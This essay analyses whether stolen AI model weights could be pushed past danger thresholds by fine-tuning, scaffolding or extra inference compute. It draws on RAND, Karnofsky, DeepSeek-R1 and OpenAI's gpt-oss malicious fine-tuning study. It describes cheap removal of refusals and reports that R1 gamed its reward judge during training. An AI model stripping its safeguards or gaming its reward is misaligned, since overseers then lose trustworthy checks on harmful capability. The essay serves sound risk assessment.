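# Stolen AI models made more dangerous by fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra inference compute

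## The claim, and what a thief can change in a stolen model

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights a little so that the model predicts the text better. Anyone with a copy of the files that store the final weights can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement. Security researchers worry mostly about the theft of very capable models. A less obvious worry is that a thief may be able to take a model that passed its safety tests and make it more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it.

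A model's weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND, an American research organisation, says that someone who has the weights needs only two more things to abuse the model freely: the architecture, which is the layout into which the weights fit, and computing power to run the model. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. These figures are for an older generation of models, but they give an idea of how much less it costs to run a model than to train one.

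### Stopping below the line

A developer or regulator sets a danger threshold, the level of ability at which it will treat a model as able to help cause severe harm, for instance by guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon. Evaluators then give the model tasks and count how many it solves. Because a badly worded question or a missing tool can hide an ability, they also try to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. If the best result falls short of the threshold, the developer treats the model as below it, and the gap between the two is called the margin.

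*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for what developers should do when such a test goes badly, describes some early tests. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team early access to GPT-4 before its release, and Anthropic did the same with Claude and Claude 2. The team concluded that the versions it tested did not have the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. Like the result of any such test, this conclusion applies only to those versions under those test conditions.

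A "pause" can mean a halt after a bad test result. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all frontier developers (those building the most capable models) stop certain research once evaluations find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had a similar rule. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had determined that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the threshold at which its internal framework committed it to pausing development. The dangerous weights already exist when such a pause begins, so somebody has to guard them. Keeping the model off the market does not help much against theft. METR, which evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model before release does little about harm from theft.

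A developer can also pause earlier, while its strongest model is still below every threshold. The claim examined here is about this kind of pause.

### The claim and Karnofsky's objection

The reasoning behind the claim is that a catastrophe of the kind the thresholds describe requires a model with certain abilities. If nobody has trained such a model, a thief can't get those abilities by stealing a model. Even a developer with poor security and a spy among its engineers would then hold nothing that could kill people on a large scale.

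The core of this claim is sound. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, observe that authorities could keep models from spreading by "preventing them from being trained in the first place". Once dangerous systems exist, governments would need to control inference, the everyday running of models, and controls on training would matter less. Controlling inference is a bigger job, because many more computers can run a model than can train one. Braun, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argues that leading cyber-capable institutions would probably spend heavily to steal very capable models, and that developers are not on track to defend against these institutions' high-priority operations. Anyone who believes this has further reason to prefer stopping dangerous models before they are trained, since that policy works even when security fails.

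Barnett and colleagues, however, do not go as far as saying there is "nothing to steal". They list the power to restrict post-training separately from the power to restrict training. Their plan for a late, emergency halt also allows for monitoring or restricting the post-training and inference of existing models that pose a risk.

Holden Karnofsky objected to the stronger claim in *We're Not Ready* (2023), a post from October of that year. He wrote it for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he was associated with, and he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. He wrote that if thieves took a model's weights and copies spread widely, it would be "hard to rule out" that post-training enhancements (improvements made after the main training run) might some day make the model more dangerous. His examples were better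 fine-tuning methods and data, new plugins and tools, and new ways of getting a model to reason in steps. He concluded that training models even slightly bigger than the best of 2023 added more than a trivial amount of risk.

Karnofsky wanted the world to pause at once, and his ideal pause also covered new chips and algorithmic advances. He worried about a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that still allowed post-training improvements. His objection therefore applies to a developer that stops just short of the line and then relaxes about the weights it already has. It is a weak argument against stopping much earlier.

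PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, accepts the underlying point. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a ceiling of 10^25 arithmetic operations for training large general models. The group admits that it cannot be certain this ceiling is safe, because changes in training data, training algorithms or "runtime usage" can greatly improve a model. On another page, PauseAI warns against relying fully on model evaluations.

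As it stands, the objection is hard to act on, because "hard to rule out" is true of nearly every model, including weak ones that anyone can download today. It gives a reason to guard one set of weights rather than another only if someone can estimate how much enhancement improves a model and how much that costs.

### Three changes open to a thief

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights at a small fraction of the original cost. Suppose a model declines to write software that breaks into computers. A thief can train it on examples of compliance until it stops declining, and on solved security exercises in the hope that it gets better at solving them. Removing a refusal uncovers an ability the model already had, and careful evaluators will have allowed for it. Teaching the model something it could not do before is more troubling for anyone who relied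 on the evaluation. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* raises this second possibility, that a base model may pass its safety evaluation and then develop new dangerous capabilities through further training or modification.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, plans and repeated turns without changing its weights. Without a scaffold, a model asked to repair a faulty program has to write the repair in one attempt, without running the code. If a scaffold runs the repaired program and returns the error message, the model can correct its mistakes as a human programmer would.

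The third change is to use more inference compute, the computing needed to run a model, which people often count in tokens per task. The thief can let the model reason for longer, or give it the same problem many times and keep the best answer.

There is a standard measure for repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

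pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task 1% of the time, an evaluator who tries it once, or even five times, will most likely record a failure. With 69 attempts, the odds of at least one success are about even. With 367 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.99^367, or about 2.5%, so the same unchanged model has about a 97.5% chance of solving the task at least once. If each attempt used a million tokens, all 367 would cost less than $1,900 at RAND's old price.

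This calculation overstates the thief's chances in some ways. A success rate of 1% across a hundred tasks might mean that the model solves each task one time in a hundred, or that it always solves one task and never solves the other ninety-nine, in which case repeated attempts don't help. The thief must also recognise a success. This is easy in a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which finding a hidden string proves success, but someone with 367 candidate recipes for a dangerous compound would need a laboratory and a lot of time to find the one that works. In a live attack, failed attempts may also alert the defender.

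Scaffolds and inference compute are more effective together than separately. As an invented example, if an operation has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a run without retries succeeds about once in a thousand tries. If a scaffold notices when a step has failed and allows up to five attempts at each, every step succeeds about 97% of the time and the whole run about 73% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent, but the example shows why a low score on a long task can be falsely reassuring if software can detect the failures.

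A paying customer can do some of this by building a scaffold around the developer's service or buying many attempts, but the developer can monitor that customer, filter the answers and close the account. RAND notes that someone who has the weights can abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. A thief can also fine-tune it for any purpose.

### The margin as an inequality

Karnofsky's worry can now take a more exact form. Let B be the ability of the bare model, E the improvement that the evaluators' elicitation adds, and T the danger threshold. The evaluators measure B + E, so the margin is

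M = T − (B + E).

The thief starts from the same B and adds a gain G. The stolen model crosses the threshold if B + G > T, which is the same as

G − E > M.

The model becomes dangerous if the thief's gain beyond what the evaluators already elicited is larger than the margin. Suppose the threshold is 60 on some scale of ability, the bare model scores 35, and the evaluators' tools and repeated attempts raise it to 50. The margin is then 10 points. A thief who improves the bare model by 20 points reaches 55, only 5 points above what the evaluators elicited. The thief needs to improve the bare model by more than 25 points to cross the threshold.

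Readers can easily forget to subtract E. If a paper reports that a new scaffold doubles a model's score, a reader may count the whole doubling against the developer's margin, even though the developer's evaluators had already used a scaffold just as good. Evaluators make the opposite mistake when they test a model with hardly any help and treat the result as its ceiling. E is then close to zero, and nearly all of the thief's gain counts against the margin.

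The inequality is a simplification because it treats ability as one number, when a model can have a wide margin in biology and a thin one in hacking. Gains also overlap. A model that has learned in fine-tuning to check its own work may benefit less from a scaffold that checks it again, so adding up separately measured gains will often overstate the total. M is also an estimate, since the tests may miss an ability altogether.

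The pause claim leaves the size of M in the inequality open, because a developer that halts "before a dangerous model" could be years short of the threshold or only a week short. If it is years short, M may be so large that no plausible enhancement closes it, and the claim is then right for practical purposes. The claim may be badly wrong for a developer that halts a week short.

### Why the margin has to last

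A developer that finds a new weakness in a model on its own servers can test the model again, add safeguards or switch it off, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an online post arguing for limits on chip production, compares leaked weights to published ones because nobody can recall either. Researchers have proposed models that resist fine-tuning, and models that run only on specific hardware, so that a stolen copy would be of little use. Barnett and colleagues give both ideas their lowest readiness grade, which is for measures that have no working prototype or whose important aspects are still undefined.

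G therefore grows over time, because the evaluators could use only the methods available on the day of the test, while the thief can also use whatever anyone invents afterwards. The claim holds only if G(t) − E stays below M at every later time t for as long as somebody keeps a copy. To be sure of this, a developer would have to forecast the progress of other people's research over several years.

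*AI breakout time*, a post of September 2026 on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring the margin in time for this sort of reason. The model is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. On this proposal, negotiators of a pause would ask how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, and would set the limit so that the answer came out at two to three years. The author wants that much because the estimate might be far off and the true figure should still be at least a year. The distance also shrinks unevenly: since models now help to build their successors, going from 80% of the way to 100% takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. The author's "gut instinct" is that a pause begun in autumn 2026 should include destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and of Anthropic's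 Mythos and Fable 5.1. The post was admittedly a rush job, its numbers are one person's judgement, and its rogue team may train new models as well as improve old ones, so the breakout time is not a measure of post-training gains alone. Still, it starts from the position that a limit can be harmless in itself and too close to danger all the same. (Destroying weights, one might add, does nothing about a copy that a thief already has.)

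A theft may also matter less over time, because equally capable models become easier to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, training an equal model from scratch takes about an eighth as much computing after two years. The stolen model may be more capable by then, but a thief has more ways to get something as good without stealing it. If a published model of the same strength exists, the theft adds little danger. The added danger depends on the gap between the stolen model and the best one that anybody can download, with the same enhancements applied to both.

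### Valuable to steal, dangerous to lose

A model that is well below every threshold can still be worth stealing. Banerjee lists possible motives in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written. A thief might remove the safeguards to use the model for surveillance or weapons work, sell the weights to a government that might pay $100 million or more, or publish them out of conviction. For a country trying to catch up, the most valuable target might be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, which it could use in its own laboratories.

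Banerjee also gives reasons why stolen weights may sell for less than one would expect. A thief without the developer's data centres could not undercut its prices. A buyer could learn the architecture from the weights, but few of the training methods. If free models are only a couple of months behind, a buyer also gains little by paying. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, likewise puts any company's lead over its closest competitor at no more than a few months. He also mentions distillation, in which an attacker trains a similar model on the original's outputs without access to its weights.

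In the ordinary sense of "valuable", the claim that there is "nothing valuable to steal" is false of almost any leading model. The claim worth defending is that the developer has nothing dangerous to lose. Value still matters, because it affects how likely a theft is, while the margin affects how much harm can follow. A gang that steals a model to sell it puts the weights within reach of buyers who want them for other purposes. A stolen model that speeds up AI research may also help its new owner train a successor that crosses the threshold, even if no amount of enhancement takes the stolen model that far.

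### Who the thief is

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use. Each category describes an operation by its people, time, money and starting position.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
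| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; much less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or inside access | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
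| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budgets cover the break-in but not what the thief does to the model afterwards, which takes different skills and equipment. A criminal group in OC3 may know a great deal about breaking into networks but nothing about training models. It would have to recruit someone who does, and find hardware for a model whose files may run to terabytes. A government can use its own laboratories and data centres. Banerjee doubts that Russia has enough chips to compete with OpenAI on price, but an intelligence agency does not need to make a profit, and serving one agency takes far less hardware than serving the public.

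A state capable of an OC5 operation already has skilled hackers and often weapons programmes, so a moderately improved model may add little to what it can do. The same model could make more difference to a criminal or terrorist group, which starts with much less, although such a group is less able to steal the weights or improve them.

This division holds only while the thief keeps the weights private. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish a stolen model, because it would harm them diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. An insider or an activist might choose to publish, and then people other than the thief could improve the model. G is then the best gain that anyone with a copy achieves, and others can download the improved version. Karnofsky's sentence was about a model that is stolen and then becomes widely available, and his objection is strongest in that case. If a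 state keeps its copy private, the objection depends on what that state can and wants to do.

### What evidence can test

Whether an early pause leaves nothing dangerous to steal is therefore partly an empirical question. It depends on how much fine-tuning, scaffolds and inference compute can improve a model, and on the resources this takes. Some researchers express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match it, which allows a rough comparison with the gap between one generation of models and the next. Nearly anyone with the weights could make an enhancement that takes $1,000 and a weekend, but mostly states and rich companies could make one that needs a research team and a large cluster of chips.

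The hardest premise to check is how much of the gain evaluators already capture. A study that compares an enhanced model with a bare one measures G, but the inequality depends on G − E. To measure that difference, researchers have to compare the enhanced model's performance with the best its evaluators could get from the same model, preferably again a year or two later, using methods developed since the original test.

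## Estimates of how much ability is gained after pretraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much ability people add to a model after pretraining, the main training run. They used only results that other researchers had published, and converted them into compute-equivalent gains where the data allowed. The newest model they covered was GPT-4, so their figures are out of date, but people still use the unit.

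They sorted enhancements into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a calculator or web browser. Prompting changes the model's input text, for instance by asking it to reason step by step. Scaffolding is the surrounding software described earlier. Solution choice means producing many candidate answers and picking one. Data enhancements supply better examples for fine-tuning.

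### How to compute the gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different advance from a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. Training compute offers a common scale because ability usually rises with it fairly regularly. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test without an enhancement and p* with it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute a model would need to score p* without the enhancement.

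To estimate C′, one needs a scaling curve, which shows how plain models' scores rise with training compute. The simplest assumption is that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If R times the compute adds D points to a plain model's score, and the enhancement adds d points, then

gain = R^(d/D).

In one case, Davidson and colleagues examine a verifier, a model that grades candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that the best one can be chosen. Training the verifier on human marks for every step, and not just on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller model (72% against 52%), so the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. The comparison was between two verifiers, so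 this figure measures the gain over an older enhancement. That makes it more useful for assessing a stolen model, since competent evaluators will already have applied the older enhancement.

Most papers did not contain enough data for a curve. In those cases Davidson and colleagues looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, which gives a lower bound. Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use five tools, outscored GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Here is one example of each type from their survey:

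| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
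| Solution choice | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains that could be estimated were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, published a summary under the same title that gives the gain as "5 to 20x" more compute at less than 1% of the cost. The body of that summary gives a range of 5 to 30, with one-time costs below 10% and often below 0.1%. The 1% is therefore a typical figure, not a maximum. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers, one of the most effective enhancements, took about 10% of the original training compute.

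Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01% is $5,000, which a single professional hacker could afford. Labour is extra, and the 800,000 step-by-step marks for the verifier would have taken more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. But computing for fine-tuning was already getting cheaper. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) listed methods that reduce its cost, including one that cuts the memory needed 15-fold by combining low-precision storage with training only a small set of added weights. They argued that falling costs would on balance help small groups that want to carry out attacks, as long as suitable training data exist, though they did not think the models of 2023 were much use for a chemical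 attack.

There are good reasons not to rely on any single gain in the table. Researchers who invent an enhancement tend to choose tests on which it does well. A gain can also be huge because extra training compute barely helps on that test, which puts D close to zero and makes R^(d/D) very large. This is probably why the cleaned scientific papers, together with majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers), produced a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues call some of these gains implausibly high. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

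### From a gain to a danger threshold

Suppose evaluators test a model without any enhancements, and the model would need 6 times the training compute to reach the danger threshold. A thief whose enhancements are equivalent to a 5-fold increase in training compute would not reach the threshold, but one with a 20-fold gain would pass it. A 6-fold margin is not wide by the standards of the field. OpenAI historically raised training compute about 100-fold from one GPT generation to the next, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On a logarithmic scale, a 5-fold gain is about a third of such a generation and a 20-fold gain about two thirds.

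If the thief has two enhancements worth 5 and 3 on their own, the gains multiply to 15 when they work independently, which takes the model past the threshold. The total stays at 5, below the threshold, if they overlap fully because both correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish and the true total is often much lower than the product, but they found too few studies that report enhancements both separately and together to test this. One exception is AlphaCode, a coding system whose developers added six techniques one after another. A version with a billion parameters, or weights, went from solving 6.7% of problems to 12.2%, and two of the six techniques accounted for the entire net improvement.

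The calculation must also account for the gains evaluators have already achieved. Because these gains multiply, it becomes G ÷ E instead of G − E. If the evaluators had already used enhancements worth a factor of 4, and the threshold lay a factor of 6 beyond their result, the thief would need a total gain of 24, so even the 20-fold gain would fall short. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators use the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and set protective measures to start before a model reaches the dangerous level.

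How large that buffer should be depends on how quickly enhancements improve. Eli and Joel, working for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of frontier models, tried to turn the 2023 survey into a trend over time. Their work explicitly considered stolen models, as well as leaked and published ones. They produced only "very rough estimates", warned that these involved a lot of guesswork, and concluded that forecasters needed experiments to do better. They most wanted to know how well enhancements combine and how they affect tests of dangerous abilities. Their estimates are too rough to give a developer a usable number for how much a stolen model might improve in three years.

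### DeepSeek-V3 before and after reinforcement learning

The biggest change since the 2023 survey is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The clearest published case comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, because it shows the same pretrained model before and after this training. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. From it, DeepSeek made R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and its main model, R1, by reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked examples.

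DeepSeek describes the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program checks them, and each answer gets a score relative to its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 answers out of 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, or easier problems to start on.

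On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the base model got 15.6% of answers right on average. DeepSeek's first version of the paper, from January 2025, reported 71.0% for R1-Zero. A later version reports 77.9%, as does the supplement to the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1-Zero reached 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 answers to each question. R1 scored 79.8% without voting.

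The size of the improvement depends heavily on where one starts. V3, the version that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned for ordinary users, scored 39.2%. Measured from the base model, R1-Zero gained 62 points. Measured from V3, R1 gained 41. The improvement also varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
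| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

Models may score well on published competitions partly because they memorised the answers. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that matched test material from its mathematics pretraining data, but admits that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Scores also rose on the Chinese olympiad, which took place after the base model's data ended in July 2024. This suggests that memorisation does not explain all of the improvement.

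All this training was cheap. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips. With the worked examples and the later training of R1, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, according to the supplement. That excludes pretraining, staff and trial runs on a smaller model, but a thief who follows a published method can skip much of the trial and error. The $294,000 is well under the $1 million that RAND assumes a criminal group can spend on the break-in alone.

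### What is left for a thief to add

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques of this kind let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about ten, which falls within the 2023 range. In Epoch AI's example, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train with the new techniques matches an older one that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough figure, based on limited data, and says it varies between benchmarks.

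A thief in 2026 would gain that full factor only from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. If the developer has already done this training, its effects are in both the stolen weights and the test results. A developer is therefore in the worst position if it stops straight after pretraining, tests the raw model and is reassured by the results. In DeepSeek's case, such a developer would have measured a mathematics score of 15.6%, and someone with the weights, the method and about $200,000 of computing could have raised it to 77.9%.

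Several findings suggest that the easy gains are mostly gone once a model has been through heavy post-training. DeepSeek's last round of reinforcement learning moved R1 from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME, and DeepSeek attributes the small gain to earlier reasoning training. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on only four problems improved accuracy by up to 30% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with especially large gains in models that had no previous training of this kind. Some old enhancements now even reduce performance. Showing a model a few solved examples was worth a factor of more than 26 on one test in the 2023 survey, but DeepSeek found that it consistently made R1 worse.

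The cost of further post-training has also changed. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so a developer could triple post-training compute at little extra cost. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this pace could not last much more than a year. Once a developer spends as much on post-training as on pretraining, a thief needs a large computing cluster to reproduce the gain in ability, and a few hundred thousand dollars is no longer enough.

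It also matters whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares answers from before and after training and finds that the model mostly shifts towards ways of reasoning that already had a high success rate, while the success rates themselves sometimes hardly change. Evaluators can find much of an ability gained this way before the training happens, by giving the model many attempts. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports the same kind of selection, but also finds that the strategies themselves improved when the training problems got harder. Its model had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than any model worth stealing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught a model to format its answers properly. After progress had seemed to stop, 2,000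 more steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient marking. Longer training therefore probably does teach a model something new, which evaluators would miss if they only sampled many answers from the model they have.

None of these works estimates how much a thief could still improve a leading 2026 model. They suggest that another cheap tenfold gain is unlikely in mathematics, where developers have trained models hardest, but they provide much less evidence about abilities that developers have not tried to improve.

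### From mathematics to harm

Those neglected abilities may well include the dangerous ones, since a developer has little reason to train a model to help with weapons. A thief could do that training, but the method that worked so well in mathematics needs a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. A program can check parts of hacking this way, but a plan for growing a pathogen has to be tested in a laboratory.

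During R1's training, DeepSeek used a model to judge helpfulness, since no simple rule could. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because R1 had learned to exploit flaws in the judge. DeepSeek responded by using human annotation for such tasks and stopping after a few hundred steps. It considers large-scale reinforcement learning without a reliable judge an unsolved problem, and a thief with less money and fewer experts would face the same problem.

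Reinforcement learning is also harder on tasks that are slow to check. In the table, R1 beats V3 by only 7 points on software repairs, compared with 41 in competition mathematics. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because each repair takes so long to check. A real network intrusion also takes many steps and gives slow feedback, so the mathematics scores are a poor guide to how much the same training would improve a hacker's model. DeepSeek expected to do better after training on more software tasks, so the small gain does not prove that there is a limit.

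Extra pretraining tends to improve many abilities at once, while many enhancements improve only one, so a 5-fold compute-equivalent gain on a mathematics test does not make a model as good at everything as one trained with 5 times the compute. This may not matter to a thief who needs only one ability, but the gain has to be in that ability. The direct way to find out whether it is would be to train the model for that ability and test the result, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for biology and hacking.

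## Experiments that fine-tune a model to be as dangerous as possible

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Published weights, like stolen ones, cannot be recalled, so before the release a team at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

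Their starting point matches the situation that worried Karnofsky. OpenAI had tested the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and found it below "High", a danger threshold in the company's internal rules, in every category they track. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The team wanted to know whether a determined adversary could raise the model to High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned versions stayed below High in both fields.

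### The assumed adversary

The team imagined an adversary who knows machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect training material on the dangerous subject and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. The budget exceeds what RAND assumes a criminal group can spend on a break-in, so the description fits a state or a company better than a gang.

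The adversary must lack skill more than money, because the computing for OpenAI's original training run would also have cost a seven-figure sum. The run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training. That estimate leaves out staff, data and failed runs.

The team simulated the adversary's fine-tuning with the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Most thieves would have worse software, so in this respect the test was harsher than most real thefts would be.

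One aim was to end refusals, so the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to near 0%, while scores on general tests such as GPQA held up. The drop in refusals was unsurprising, because others had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Steph Guerra, who has since tested several open-weight models with colleagues at RAND, describes removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

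The team's other aim was to make the model more capable, so it trained one version further on biology and web browsing, and another on security exercises.

### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four main tests of biological knowledge. None involved laboratory work, and most were harmless stand-ins for the skills an attacker would need.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
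|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that experts seldom write down | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below the experts, about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
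| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (a high-scoring expert) | Below the experts and o3 |

The team compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. Even the one-point lead is doubtful, because when OpenAI reran the tests on the release version for its model card, o3 came first on Tacit Knowledge as well.

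The biggest jump was on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned one scored above the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues found some growth in biological ability, but they attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. A careful evaluator would have done both anyway. Most of this gain therefore belongs to E in the margin inequality, and the thief's advantage is much smaller than the gain in raw scores.

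Finding errors in protocols was the model's weakest skill relative to human experts, so the team added training material aimed at it. The model still fell short of the experts, which is some evidence that targeted fine-tuning has limits.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, contributed four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well on these as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In a wider assessment that included longer design tasks and manual probing, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

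The team also tried using more inference compute by having many copies of the model answer each Tacit Knowledge question independently and taking the most common answer. The score stayed flat however many copies it used. This method can correct random errors, but not errors that most of the copies make.

OpenAI justified releasing the model partly by comparing it with models people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The team had not fine-tuned these rivals, so it probably underestimated them. In the version of their paper published at a 2026 conference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the "net new harm" from the release was limited, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is harmless. They also warn that open models could become dangerous through a series of releases,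 each only slightly better than the last.

### Results in hacking

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a set of professional-level ones for the final test. The score on the professional set rose slightly but stayed within the confidence intervals of the original model's score, so the rise may be due to chance. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

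OpenAI also used a cyber range, a set of five simulated networks in which the model had to chain several steps to reach a goal, as an intruder would. No model, including o3, succeeded in any unaided attempt. Wallace and colleagues expect that a human professional could solve all five.

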